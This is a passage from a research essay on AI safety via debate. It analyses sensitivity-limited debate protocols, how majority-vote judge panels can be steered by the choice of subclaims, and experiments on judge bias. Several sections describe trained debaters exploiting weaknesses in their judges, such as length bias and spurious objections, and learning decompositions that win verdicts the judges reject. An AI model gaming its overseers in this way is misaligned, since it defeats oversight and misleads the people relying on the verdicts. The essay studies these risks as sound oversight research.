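Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any aggregator. Take the answers that Alice has given to her subclaims. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if someone reversed all of them, would reverse the answer to the whole claim. Now give each sensitive block B a weight w(B), so that:

- no weight is negative, and
- for each subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

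The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that these conditions allow. It is high when there are many small blocks that don't overlap, because a fatal error could then be in any of many places.

When all n subclaims in a conjunction are answered yes, each is a sensitive block by itself, since one "no" would make the conjunction false. Each block can have a weight of 1, so the value is n. In the example with 600 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 100 of the 400 supporting papers. Dividing the 400 into four blocks of 100, each with a weight of 1, gives a total of 4, and no other weighting gives a higher total. A narrow majority of 50 out of 99 has a value of 50.

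The value depends on both the aggregator and Alice's answers. If she denies a conjunction by answering no to exactly one of its subclaims, every sensitive block must include that subclaim, so the value is only 1. One false subclaim is enough to refute a conjunction, and Bob knows that he needs to check the one Alice denied.

The fractional block sensitivity can also be calculated by giving weights to the subclaims instead of the blocks, and Bob can use this calculation to decide what to do. It equals the smallest total weight the subclaims can have if the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. In the example, each of the 400 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/100 and the other papers get none.

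The debate then runs as follows, with a sensitivity limit ρ and a number of rounds d that everyone knows in advance:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits it into subclaims and answers each one. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
4. If it doesn't, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights from the second calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to that subclaim by splitting it in the same way.
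5. After d splits, the judge answers the one remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know whether any part of it is true.

### How often a lie comes to light

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and find splits that stay within the limit. If her original answer is wrong, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. The proof follows the lie down through the splits:

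1. Alice is defending a wrong answer, and the aggregator derives it from her answers to the subclaims. At least one of those must also be wrong, because correct answers would have produced the correct result.
2. Correcting all her wrong answers would change the result, so the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block.
3. That block has a weight of at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to no more than ρ. Bob's draw therefore lands in the block with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
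4. If it does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d successful draws, the judge contradicts her.

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and 300 repetitions expose it about 99% of the time. If each split has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean asking the judge 970,299 questions.

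Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box, using only the judge's answers and not how it reaches them. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker must ask the judge at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to be right with probability at least 1 − ε. For 90% reliability with a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is at least 52 questions. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree of subclaims and has an honest Bob to help, because whichever questions the checker tends to ask, changing some set of final answers that it rarely checks would reverse the result.

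The protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger. They apply to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

### A panel in the judge's seat

Li and colleagues represent human judgment as a function that gives one yes-or-no answer to each question. The mathematics does not require this function to represent a single person. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges to counter judges who cling to their prior beliefs. The rest of this section applies the 2026 paper's definitions to a panel that decides by majority vote. The paper reports no result for such a panel.

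Suppose the triage system must meet a third requirement, R, that it keeps patients' records private. All three judges agree that the city should allow the system if and only if P, Q and R all hold. Judge 1, previously the system's only supporter, thinks it fails R.

| | P: shortens waiting enough | Q: errors fall fairly | R: records stay private | C: the city should allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
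| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | 0–3 |

The aggregator is conjunction, the sensitivity limit is 4, and the debate lasts one round. Alice claims that C is true, splits it into P, Q and R, and answers yes to all three. The split has a sensitivity of 3, which is within the limit, so Bob has no grounds to object. He draws one of the three premises uniformly at random. The panel would uphold any of them by 2 to 1, so Alice wins.

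By the theorem, Alice should lose at least a quarter of such debates when her original answer is wrong. But if her answer is wrong because the panel unanimously rejects C, she loses none of them, and repeating the debate doesn't change that. The verdict now depends only on the number of rounds. With no rounds of splitting, the panel would vote on C directly and Alice would lose 0 to 3.

The theorem still holds, because it assumes that correct answers to the subclaims yield the correct answer to the claim. If "correct" means "what the majority of the panel would say", the correct answers are yes to P, Q and R but no to C, so conjunction doesn't qualify as an aggregator. The first step of the proof fails here because Alice is defending an answer the panel rejects, yet the panel agrees with all her answers to the subclaims, so Bob has no wrong answer to find among them.

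The assumption would hold if the correct answer to C were defined as whatever follows from the panel's verdicts on the premises, but this would mean adopting the premise-based rule. Alice would then be telling the truth and would deserve to win, and the theorem would guarantee a verdict that every judge rejects.

Asking the judges to check the aggregator wouldn't reveal the problem, because each judge accepts that P, Q and R are jointly necessary and sufficient for C, and each judge's own opinions fit that rule. If any one judge decided alone, then in a third of debates Bob would draw the premise that judge denies and Alice would lose, as the theorem implies she should. The assumption fails only when the panel combines its members' opinions by majority vote.

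### Why a stricter limit doesn't solve the problem

A sensitivity limit below 3 would rule out this split. But the original triage panel reversed its verdict with only two premises, which have a sensitivity of 2. Ruling that case out would require a limit below 2, which would stop Alice from defending any conjunction of two or more subclaims.

Even aggregators that tolerate several errors are vulnerable. Suppose the judges agree that the city should allow the system if and only if most of nine considerations favour it. Each judge finds that only four do, so all three reject the system. Their opinions can overlap so that six considerations have two supporters each and the other three have none. The panel then finds six of the nine in the system's favour, and the system passes. Alice's sensitivity is again only 3, because at least two of her six positive answers would have to be wrong to overturn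 the result. A low sensitivity makes wrong answers easier to find, but that doesn't help when the panel endorses every answer.

Agreeing on the aggregator in advance limits Alice, but only in one direction. If every split must be a conjunction, she can exploit the panel to turn a no into a yes but not the reverse. If any one of several grounds were enough, the bias would be the opposite. The parties may therefore favour one side when they choose the aggregator, before anyone has proposed a subclaim.

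### The same panel under the earlier protocols

The older safeguards fare no better on this panel if its majority verdicts take the place of the single judge's answers.

| Protocol | Who proposes subclaims | Who picks one to pursue | What should stop a bad split | What happens on this panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, prime-counting form | Alice | Bob | Bob names the false part | The panel upholds whichever premise Bob names |
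| Barnes and Christiano | Both debaters | A debater who pays, or a random draw if both pay | Objections, and the question of whether the subclaims support the answer | All three judges agree that the premises, taken together, support C |
| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Alice | Alice | Bob's probabilities, which defeat unstable splits | Bob does best by predicting that C is true |
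| Li and colleagues | Alice | Bob, by a weighted random draw | The limit on sensitivity | The split has a sensitivity of 3 and passes a limit of 4 |

Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, the opponent wants the debate to end immediately with a direct vote on C. But either debater can continue it, so the supporter can accept a penalty to pursue any of the three premises and win the vote on it. The extra question about misleading subclaims doesn't help the opponent, because it concerns the link between the premises and the conclusion, which no judge disputes.

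In prover-estimator debate, the panel's votes reward Bob for a forecast that every judge would call wrong. Suppose there is one split and the stability parameter is 4. If Bob starts by saying that C is certainly false, as the whole panel believes, then when Alice presents the premises he must either call them probably true, which contradicts his estimate for C, or call at least one of them doubtful and have the panel contradict him when Alice pursues it. Either way, Alice can then get at least 1/4 of a point under the protocol's scoring rule. If Bob instead says from the start that C and all its premises are certainly true, she gets only 1/16. If Bob is trained to keep Alice's score low, he would therefore learn to predict approval of a system that all three judges would reject.

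## Experiments on splitting and ordering questions, with people and with language models

The reversals described so far follow by arithmetic from the judges' votes, but how much they matter in practice depends on how people and models behave. Experiments on this are easy to misread because a decomposition can affect a verdict in several ways. Splitting a question may change what the judges believe, or the voting rule may change the result while every judge's beliefs stay the same. A debater trained to win may learn to exploit either effect. Most experiments test only one of these possibilities, and evidence for one provides little evidence about the others.

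### How people choose between two ways of counting

Kornhauser and Sager wanted judges to hold a metavote to decide which votes count when majorities conflict. Experiments by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon suggest that people making this choice consider the outcome each rule would produce.

Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, told 1,092 people about seven administrators who must decide whether to move an employee to a post meant for someone young and trilingual. Four administrators think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think the employee is both. Participants saw all the votes and rated whether they preferred a single vote on the whole profile (the conclusion-based rule) or a vote on each criterion (the premise-based rule). In some versions everyone wanted the post and in others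 nobody did. Some versions also replaced "trilingual" with "strong experience in team management", which young people seldom have.

| Share who preferred the premise-based rule | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants the post | 50% | 52% |
| Nobody wants the post | 35% | 42% |

The premise-based rule moves the employee in all four versions, and participants liked it better when the move was a reward. They also liked it somewhat better when the two criteria rarely go together. Bonnefon suggests that people who don't expect to find both qualities in one person settle for someone who has each quality in the view of a majority. Both effects were small compared with the effect of simplicity. Participants generally found the single vote simpler, and their ratings of simplicity accounted for about 16% of the variation in their preferences, while the desirability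 of the post accounted for 1.5%.

Each participant saw only one version, so the study couldn't show whether anyone switched rules. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) therefore had people choose twice. One group of 260 people saw seven experts' votes on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated", again with four votes for each quality and two for both. After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same table with the labels "incompetent" and "unmotivated". Another 244 people did the same with "or" in place of "and". In their table, each quality had three votes, but five experts thought the employee had at least one of the two.

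| Claim about the employee | Rule that accepts it | Accepted with positive labels | Accepted with negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has both qualities | Premise-based | 61% | 45% |
| Has at least one | Conclusion-based | 57% | 44% |

In the first group, at least 16% of participants must have switched rules between two tables with the same pattern of yes and no. Bonnefon suggests that they were trying to avoid different mistakes. Wrongly denying that someone is competent seems worse than wrongly granting it, while wrongly calling someone incompetent seems worse than failing to notice incompetence. Each rule is better at avoiding one kind of mistake, so switching could be reasonable. The data don't show whether people did this deliberately. Bonnefon warns that if they react automatically to the wording, a party that controls the wording can push them towards the rule it prefers.

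The word "framing" can mislead here, because the positive and negative versions describe different opinions. An expert who votes yes on "incompetent" believes the opposite of one who votes yes on "competent". The matching versions are in different experiments. Saying that someone is "competent and motivated" is the same as denying that they are "incompetent or unmotivated", and the experts' opinions are identical in these two versions. In the first, 61% of participants chose the verdict that favoured the employee, and in the second, 56% did. For the other matching pair, the figures are 57% and 55%. In all four versions, a modest majority chose whichever rule helped the employee. On this evidence, a debater would gain little by restating a claim in negative terms.

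This matters for who should choose the voting rule, because a metavote that judges hold after seeing the tallies may turn into a second vote on the outcome. The experiments are limited because participants counted other people's votes, had nothing at stake and always saw the positive version first. Some may also have struggled with the task. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, mentions that many people who tried out the materials seemed unable to apply the premise-based rule correctly.

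### A flying club and its agenda

In Bonnefon's studies the experimenter supplied the premises and nobody tried to steer the result. Michael Levine and Charles Plott studied an attempt to steer a vote in a large flying club they belonged to, which had to choose which aircraft to own. Plott and Levine (1978) report in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members disagreed strongly. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott (1986) adds in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that the agenda was aimed at the fleet one member liked best, and that no other member knew this. The agenda's design relied on an untested theory and on little knowledge of what most members wanted, but the club chose that member's favorite fleet.

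The club might have chosen the same fleet under any agenda, so Levine and Plott recreated the vote in a laboratory. They paid each participant an amount that depended on the option the group chose. The payments roughly matched the preferences club members had reported in a questionnaire after the meeting, but Levine and Plott adjusted them to make the agenda less likely to succeed. Letters stood for the fleets so that feelings about aircraft couldn't affect the votes, and participants knew only their own payments. The agenda had the same mathematical structure as the club's. When the experimenters changed the agenda and kept the payments fixed, the groups' choices changed.

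Because the payments fixed what each person wanted, the experiments separate the effect of the agenda from any change of mind. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, also claim that the effect is regular enough to model mathematically, which an agenda setter needs to plan ahead. Plott points out that we can attribute the club's own decision to the agenda only if we assume that its members had preferences like those of the laboratory subjects and voted as they did.

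This is good evidence that a person who designs an agenda can steer real voters. It is weaker evidence about subclaims, because the groups eliminated rival options in stages rather than ruling on premises that imply a conclusion. The groups also had little chance to talk. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) describes the effect as clearly established where the experimenters severely restricted conversation, but says its wider range is unknown. AI judges that vote separately are closer to those restricted conditions than a human panel that deliberates.

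A panel that meets repeatedly may also respond to the person setting its agenda. *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2010) studies committees that vote on a series of independent bills. Members who return favours can trade votes without a binding agreement, which gives the chair more opportunities for manipulation, but they may also turn against a chair who manipulates them. A debater who faces the same judges many times would have to consider that risk.

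### Splitting a question can change minds

Both lines of research held voters' opinions fixed. On a real panel, dividing the question may change opinions before anyone counts the votes. Bonnefon cites two studies of juries that suggest this. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) found that juries that first agreed on the facts worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied than juries that began with the verdict. Kameda (1991) had some groups combine their opinions on the separate parts of a case before members committed to a verdict, and other groups do so afterwards. Members who disagreed with the group's result changed their opinions more, and accepted the result more readily, when the parts came first.

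Kameda's finding suggests that when votes on the premises go against the majority's view of the conclusion, some judges may change their view. If the triage panel votes on waiting times and fairness first, judges 2 and 3 might come to accept the system because both votes passed. The final tally would then show three votes for approval and no conflict. Someone who saw only that tally couldn't tell whether judges 2 and 3 were persuaded by the premises or simply gave in.

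Language models offer a simpler test, because a researcher can give a model the same claim whole or in parts. Many automated fact-checkers split a text into small claims, check each against evidence and combine the results. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of how 120 randomly chosen passages were split. Eleven splits had faults. Five slightly changed the meaning, three did not divide the text fully, two contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these splits and checking the claims again changed the scores of the 11 passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

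So accidental flaws in splitting did little harm to that system. This is only mildly reassuring about debate, because the average effect of accidental errors is weak evidence of how much harm the worst split a debater could find would do.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tests splitting on real-world claims whose subclaims have their own evidence and labels. Splitting improved the verdicts on whole claims when the evidence matched each subclaim and the subclaim labels were reliable. With noisy labels and coarser evidence, it made no difference or made the verdicts worse. In this dataset, 20.3% of the whole claims are false but only 8.3% of the subclaims are, so a checker that misses a few false subclaims can get many whole claims wrong.

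The subclaims of a contested question have no agreed labels, so a debate would resemble the less favourable condition. Both fact-checking studies concern how well one system judges the parts of a claim, not how the individually consistent views of several judges can conflict when combined.

### The same arguments in a different order

Order can affect a model's answer even when no earlier decision binds it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from models in four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), which compared pairs of answers. Swapping the two answers changed which one the model preferred in 55.4% of pairs. A judge who flipped a coin each time would change its choice in half of the pairs, and one with any steady preference for the better answer would change less often, so a rate above half means that position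 influenced the choice. All four families date from 2024, so the figure may not hold for newer judges.

In a setting closer to a debate, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge legal disputes between two parties. Reversing the order in which the parties presented their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Eight models significantly favoured one position in the order. For the others, many of the changes reflected general instability in response to a legally irrelevant difference.

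Unlike List's path-dependence, these results involve a change in the judge's own answer to a single question. Both effects could occur at once in a debate that takes subclaims one at a time. The supporter of the triage system might gain from putting fairness first because the vote on it binds the panel later, because hearing about fairness first makes the judges more favourable, or both. In Gold and List's theory of framing, the second effect is a version of the first that occurs within one person, but an experiment still has to measure them separately.

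Survey researchers test for order effects by asking one group question A and then B, and another group B and then A. The order often changes how many people say yes to each question. But the share of people who give different answers to the two questions tends to be the same in both orders, a regularity known as the QQ equality. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) applies this test to language models, using the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" in place of survey shares.

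The statistic is useful for a debate panel because the discursive dilemma depends on judges who accept one premise and reject the other. If the equality held for the triage judges' answers on waiting times and fairness, changing the order of those two questions could change which premise such judges reject, but not the expected number who reject exactly one. If the equality failed, order could also create or remove the split opinions that a dilemma needs.

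### Model panels that vote on whole answers

Awuni and colleagues found that language-model judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after allowing for answer quality. Changing the composition of a panel that was balanced between families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. An evaluator could mistake such a change for an effect of decomposition if the panels that vote on subclaims contain different models from those that vote on the whole question.

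Research on how panels of models should combine their views has mostly examined votes on complete answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares several methods, using copies of one model with different personas. Some methods require agreement among 50%, 66% or all of the copies. In others, the copies vote for one answer, rank the answers, approve several, or divide up to 25 points among them. In another, a new agent reads all the final answers and their reasoning, then writes its own answer. Carro and colleagues also compared voting with deliberation, with and without a requirement that the models reach consensus.

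All these methods decide the original question directly, as the conclusion-based rule does, so none of them tests the premise-based rule. A researcher could easily test it by asking each model about P, Q and C, then counting the same ballots under both rules. The main complication is that a model may accept both premises but reject the conclusion they imply. The researcher would need to separate such models from the rest, because one judge's inconsistency could otherwise be mistaken for a discursive dilemma.

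### What the debate experiments tested

Debate adds opponents who have a reason to look for weaknesses, but the three most relevant recent studies gave them little control over how the question was decomposed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The debaters could raise any points from the sources they received, but each judge ruled alone and only on the whole claim.

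In the study, argument changed judges' views, mostly for the better. Judges who started with mainstream beliefs ended with a different answer in 24% of debates, and those who started with skeptical beliefs did so in 28%. Mainstream judges went from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. The two groups had the divided opinions a panel would need, but nobody combined their votes, so the study did not test whether a voting rule would produce reversals.

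Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied changes of view that have less to do with evidence. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias by moving information so that it served as an early anchor, adding an extra reason and more words, using jargon, or including fallacies. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the rewriting shifted judgments towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

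The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The interval for anchoring, the method closest to choosing an order, ran from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 20.4. Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates on six language models, keeping a rewritten debate only if at least one model shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away. The result therefore applies to manipulations selected to work, not to typical rhetoric. A script fixed the points each side made, and no panel voted.

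Neither study trained its debaters against the judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained debaters against a judge on mathematics problems. One model learned to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model, which the experimenters never updated, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The experimenters used the true answers only to measure the results.

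In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Nobody had told the model about this weakness. Limits of up to 150 words on the critiques stopped this, but also prevented Bob from explaining some points fully. Kenton and colleagues also report that concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found that critics exploited a judge by raising spurious objections.

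With the limits in place, a model trained with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model that only had to convince the judge and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. More importantly, the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer when there was a critic. This suggests that although training can teach a debater to exploit a judge, adding an opponent can make that harder.

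An opponent may help less against a favourable decomposition, because in the triage panel case Bob would have no mistake to point out. A word limit wouldn't help, since proposing separate votes on speed and fairness takes very few words. The experiment supports the general point that reward leads debaters to weaknesses nobody pointed out to them, but it doesn't show them discovering a weakness in a voting rule. There were no subclaims to vote on, and Alice's reward was the average of eight verdicts from the same judge.

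| Experiment | Who judged | Could debaters choose subclaims for separate rulings? | Did a panel vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, each ruling alone | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people, each judging one debate | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | One model, sampled eight times | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Groups of people and groups of models | No | Yes, on the whole question |
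| Barnes and colleagues | One person per debate | Yes | No |

None of these experiments puts subclaims chosen by debaters before a panel.

An experiment on the full problem would have to measure the possible effects separately. Researchers could let debaters propose premises for a contested question, then ask each judge privately about every premise and about the conclusion. Counting the same ballots under the premise-based rule and as a direct vote on the conclusion would show how much the rule alone changes the verdict. A second set of panels could hear the same arguments without the question being split, and any difference in their opinions of the conclusion would show how much the split changes judges' minds. The researchers could then train one group of debaters on premise-based verdicts and another on direct votes. If the first group increasingly proposed premises that pass while most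 judges still rejected the conclusion, it would have learned to exploit the rule and not just to persuade.

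## Arguments for and against fixing the decomposition in advance

No experiment on trained debaters has settled whether they should choose the subclaims, so the case for taking that choice away from them rests on argument. Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the designer (whoever writes the rules of the debate) would fix in advance.

### What a designer can fix

| What the designer fixes | In the triage case | What the debaters can still choose |
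|---|---|---|
| The rule that combines subclaims | C holds only if every subclaim holds | The subclaims |
| The subclaims | The panel rules on P and Q | The order, if C is also on the ballot |
| The subclaims and their order | P, then Q, then C | How to split P and Q further |
| A template for a class of questions | Every medical system must save time and treat patients fairly | Which class a question belongs to, and what "fairly" means there |

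Li and colleagues fix only the combining rule and let Alice propose subclaims during the debate. At the other extreme, a designer could write out in advance every subclaim a judge might see.

The designer also has to decide how specific the listed subclaims should be. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, describe a case where this choice determines the outcome. Suppose a triage system needs at least one benefit and at least one safeguard. Shorter waits or freeing up nurses would count as a benefit, and a doctor's review or an outside audit as a safeguard.

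| | Shorter waits | Freed nurses | Some benefit | Doctor's review | Outside audit | Some safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Votes for and against | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–1 |

If the panel votes on "some benefit" and "some safeguard", both pass and the city approves the system, but if it votes on the four detailed statements, all fail and the city refuses. So if a designer fixes the two general premises but lets the debaters split them further, the verdict can still depend on how they split them.

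### Keeping the choice from people who gain by it

The simplest argument for fixing the decomposition in advance is that nobody who gains from a verdict should choose what the panel votes on. This argument supports letting the designer choose only if the choice can change the verdict, the debaters gain from the verdict, and the designer has less at stake than they do.

The choice of decomposition can change the verdict when the judges' views are split in certain ways and the panel votes on premises. If the panel votes only on C, a debater's decomposition can still persuade judges, but it can't override their votes. Debaters clearly have a stake in the verdict, since training rewards them for winning. The designer's neutrality is doubtful, because the designer may be the company that built the debaters or, in the triage case, a hospital department that wants to buy the system.

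A designer who writes the premises before anyone knows the judges' views can't tailor them to a particular panel, which is an improvement on letting someone like the central bank's chair choose them. But even an untargeted list biases the result. Among the 64 equally likely panels counted earlier, voting on two requirements instead of on C itself raises the number that accept C from 10 to 16. Voting on two alternative grounds lowers it from 54 to 48. So a city that adopts a list of requirements to be strict may approve more systems than it would by asking the panel directly whether to approve them.

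Fixing the list also does nothing about judges who misreport their views on it.

### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two cities consider the same triage system, and their panels hear the same arguments and hold the same views as the original three judges. In one city, the supporter gets separate votes on waiting times and fairness, and the system passes. In the other, the opponent gets a direct vote on the system, and it fails. The manufacturer could fairly complain that the difference in results has nothing to do with its product. Using the same template in both cities would remove that difference.

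Fixing the decomposition in advance would also make the records comparable. If every panel rules on whether a system's errors are distributed fairly, then after 40 cases a hospital can see what panels tend to accept, and a new panel can explain why it departs from an earlier ruling. Findings on 40 different sets of premises, each chosen to suit one debater, would be much less useful as precedents.

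However, two cases can have the same logical form and still differ in ways that matter. Cariani (2013), in *Aggregating with Reason(s)*, compares two pairs of people:

- Two stockbrokers advise a client who has put equal amounts into two companies. One expects the first company's shares to rise by 10% and the second's to stay level. The other expects the reverse. Both conclude that the client's investments will gain 5%.
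- Two people in a park see a small figure in the distance. From its size and speed, both conclude that it is a child. One thinks it is a boy and the other thinks it is a girl.

In each case the two people agree on a conclusion but disagree about the more specific claims that would support it. Cariani thinks there is some pressure to say that the stockbrokers, as a pair, should not accept their shared conclusion, because each reaches it through a forecast that the other rejects. There is much less pressure to say this about the two observers in the park, because they share evidence that doesn't depend on whether the child is a boy or a girl. A voting rule that uses only the yes-or-no answers must treat these cases alike.

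The same could happen with triage systems. Two judges might both call a system unfair, one believing that it neglects only the old and the other that it neglects only the young. Another two might both rely on an audit that found large errors, and disagree only about which group suffers most. A template with a separate question for each group would treat these disagreements alike, although the second pair share a reason for their verdict. Consistency is a good argument for a template only if its items capture what makes the cases similar.

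### What the reward would teach

The argument from training is that a debater rewarded for winning will learn which decompositions win. This requires that some decompositions win more often than others, that the debater can tell which ones do, and that the reward depends on the panel's verdict.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* relies on the same mechanism for a good purpose. The paper predicts that training will lead a prover that can find both stable and unstable decompositions to use the stable ones, because it loses on average with the unstable ones. But training rewards whatever wins, and with a divided panel this includes premises that pass only because the dissenters disagree with each other. The paper also reports that obfuscated arguments "emerged naturally" in experiments by Barnes and colleagues, and takes this as a sign that training may tend towards them in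 some settings. The debaters in those experiments were people, so the results show that players who want to win can discover a misleading decomposition without instructions, but not how readily a trained model would.

To find a statement that splits two particular dissenters, a debater needs a good idea of their views. Those views are easiest to predict when the same AI judges sit in every training debate, and hardest when each debate has a new panel of people. But a debater supporting C can gain from proposing requirements without knowing the judges' views. Changing the judges often would therefore make targeted choices harder without removing the general incentive to propose requirements.

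The designer controls the last condition. If the panel's premise-based verdicts are used only to evaluate a finished system, the debaters can't learn from them. If the training reward is based on a direct vote on C, debaters can still learn which decompositions persuade judges, but not which ones produce a verdict on C that most judges reject. Someone who accepts the argument from training could therefore change the reward instead of fixing the decomposition in advance.

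Fixing the decomposition would also change what debaters learn to do. Once the triage debaters know that the panel will vote on P and Q, the opponent can concentrate on whichever premise has the narrower majority, since defeating one is enough. Debaters would put less effort into choosing the question and more into persuading the judge whose vote decides it. This is usually a better way to compete, because argument is supposed to change votes, but it may leave an important premise barely examined if its majority is safe.

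### The designer as agenda setter

Fixing the decomposition in advance moves the power to choose it from the debaters to the designer. In the Bonn and Berlin case, a designer who picked a pair of premises before the meeting would have determined the winner, perhaps without noticing.

Cariani and colleagues see no reason to expect every decision to have a primary formulation, but they allow that practical considerations, such as which issues are most urgent, may sometimes help in choosing one. Some propositions also have a recognized priority over others. List mentions the view that the result can rightly depend on the order in which propositions are considered, because constitutional propositions have a different standing from those of ordinary law. The city has no constitution for triage systems, and urgency doesn't settle whether fairness should be one premise or a separate premise for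 each group of patients.

A designer's bias also spreads further than a debater's, because a slanted template affects every question in its class in the same direction, while a debater's slanted premises affect only one verdict. The opponent can object to those premises, but neither debater can do anything about the template during the debate. However, people can read a published template and object to it before any verdict depends on it, which they can't do with premises that a debater proposes halfway through a debate.

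A fixed list isn't neutral, but that is a reason to let the debaters choose only if their opposing interests would cancel out. In the protocol by Li and colleagues and in prover-estimator debate, Bob can attack Alice's decomposition but can't replace it with his own.

### Judges with different reasons and questions without a template

Any fixed list of premises assumes that all judges treat the same propositions as premises and the same one as the conclusion. Cariani gives the example of a university deciding whether to start a basketball programme, whether to start a volleyball programme, and whether to buy a new gym. Everyone agrees that starting both programmes would require buying the gym. One administrator may support both programmes and conclude that the university should buy the gym. Another may support basketball but oppose buying the gym, and so conclude against volleyball. A third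 may support volleyball but oppose buying the gym, and so conclude against basketball.

If the designer lists the two programmes as premises and the gym as the conclusion, the list describes only the first administrator's reasoning. The other two administrators start from their views about the gym, and the panel would never count those views. Cariani adds that even people who agree on every proposition can disagree about which ones support the others. A triage judge may likewise be more confident that the city shouldn't allow the system than that the system has any particular fault.

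This objection applies to a debater's premises as much as to a designer's, but a debater can at least respond to reasoning that judges give during the debate. Suppose a judge says that a system also needs the patients' consent. If the template omits consent, the judge can either ignore a consideration they think decisive or count it as part of fairness, which makes the recorded finding misleading. Such cases will be common if developers use debate on questions that new technology has only just raised, because nobody could have written a template for those questions in advance.

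A restrictive list is useful, though, for keeping voters' private concerns out of the vote. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask, but do not settle, whether voting on premises would become more reliable, compared with voting on the conclusion, when voters ignore one of the prescribed criteria or add private concerns. However, people who disagree about a contested question also disagree about which concerns are private and which are relevant. The judge who cares about consent would say that the list left out a requirement, which the manufacturer would call a distraction.

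### Following the argument where it leads

The argument most specific to AI debate against fixing the decomposition in advance is that debate can handle large questions only because the debaters split them as they go. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large software change. The reviewing debater claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding debater traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a function from an outside library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the organization using the software runs a different version of the library. A person can then check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

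No designer could have predicted that the debate would end there. A list written in advance would have needed an entry for every step of every function to cover that point. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, the fourth level down contains 10,000 statements, and a single debate reaches one of them. The paper calls the requirement to write out a full argument "a significant sacrifice".

This is a good reason not to fix every subclaim in advance, but it doesn't count against fixing the top level, the combining rule or a general template. For example, a city could require separate findings on waiting times and fairness and still let the debaters choose the subclaims under each as the debate proceeds.

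This arrangement has the same problem as the case of benefits and safeguards. If the panel's finding on fairness itself comes from votes on smaller statements, a debater can choose those statements to get a finding that most of the judges reject. Only a direct vote on fairness prevents this, and a direct vote is useful only if the judges can assess the statement they are voting on. The designer can therefore fully protect only the subclaims that the judges could have assessed without debate, but debate is meant for the ones they couldn't.

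### Is the premise-based answer the wrong one?

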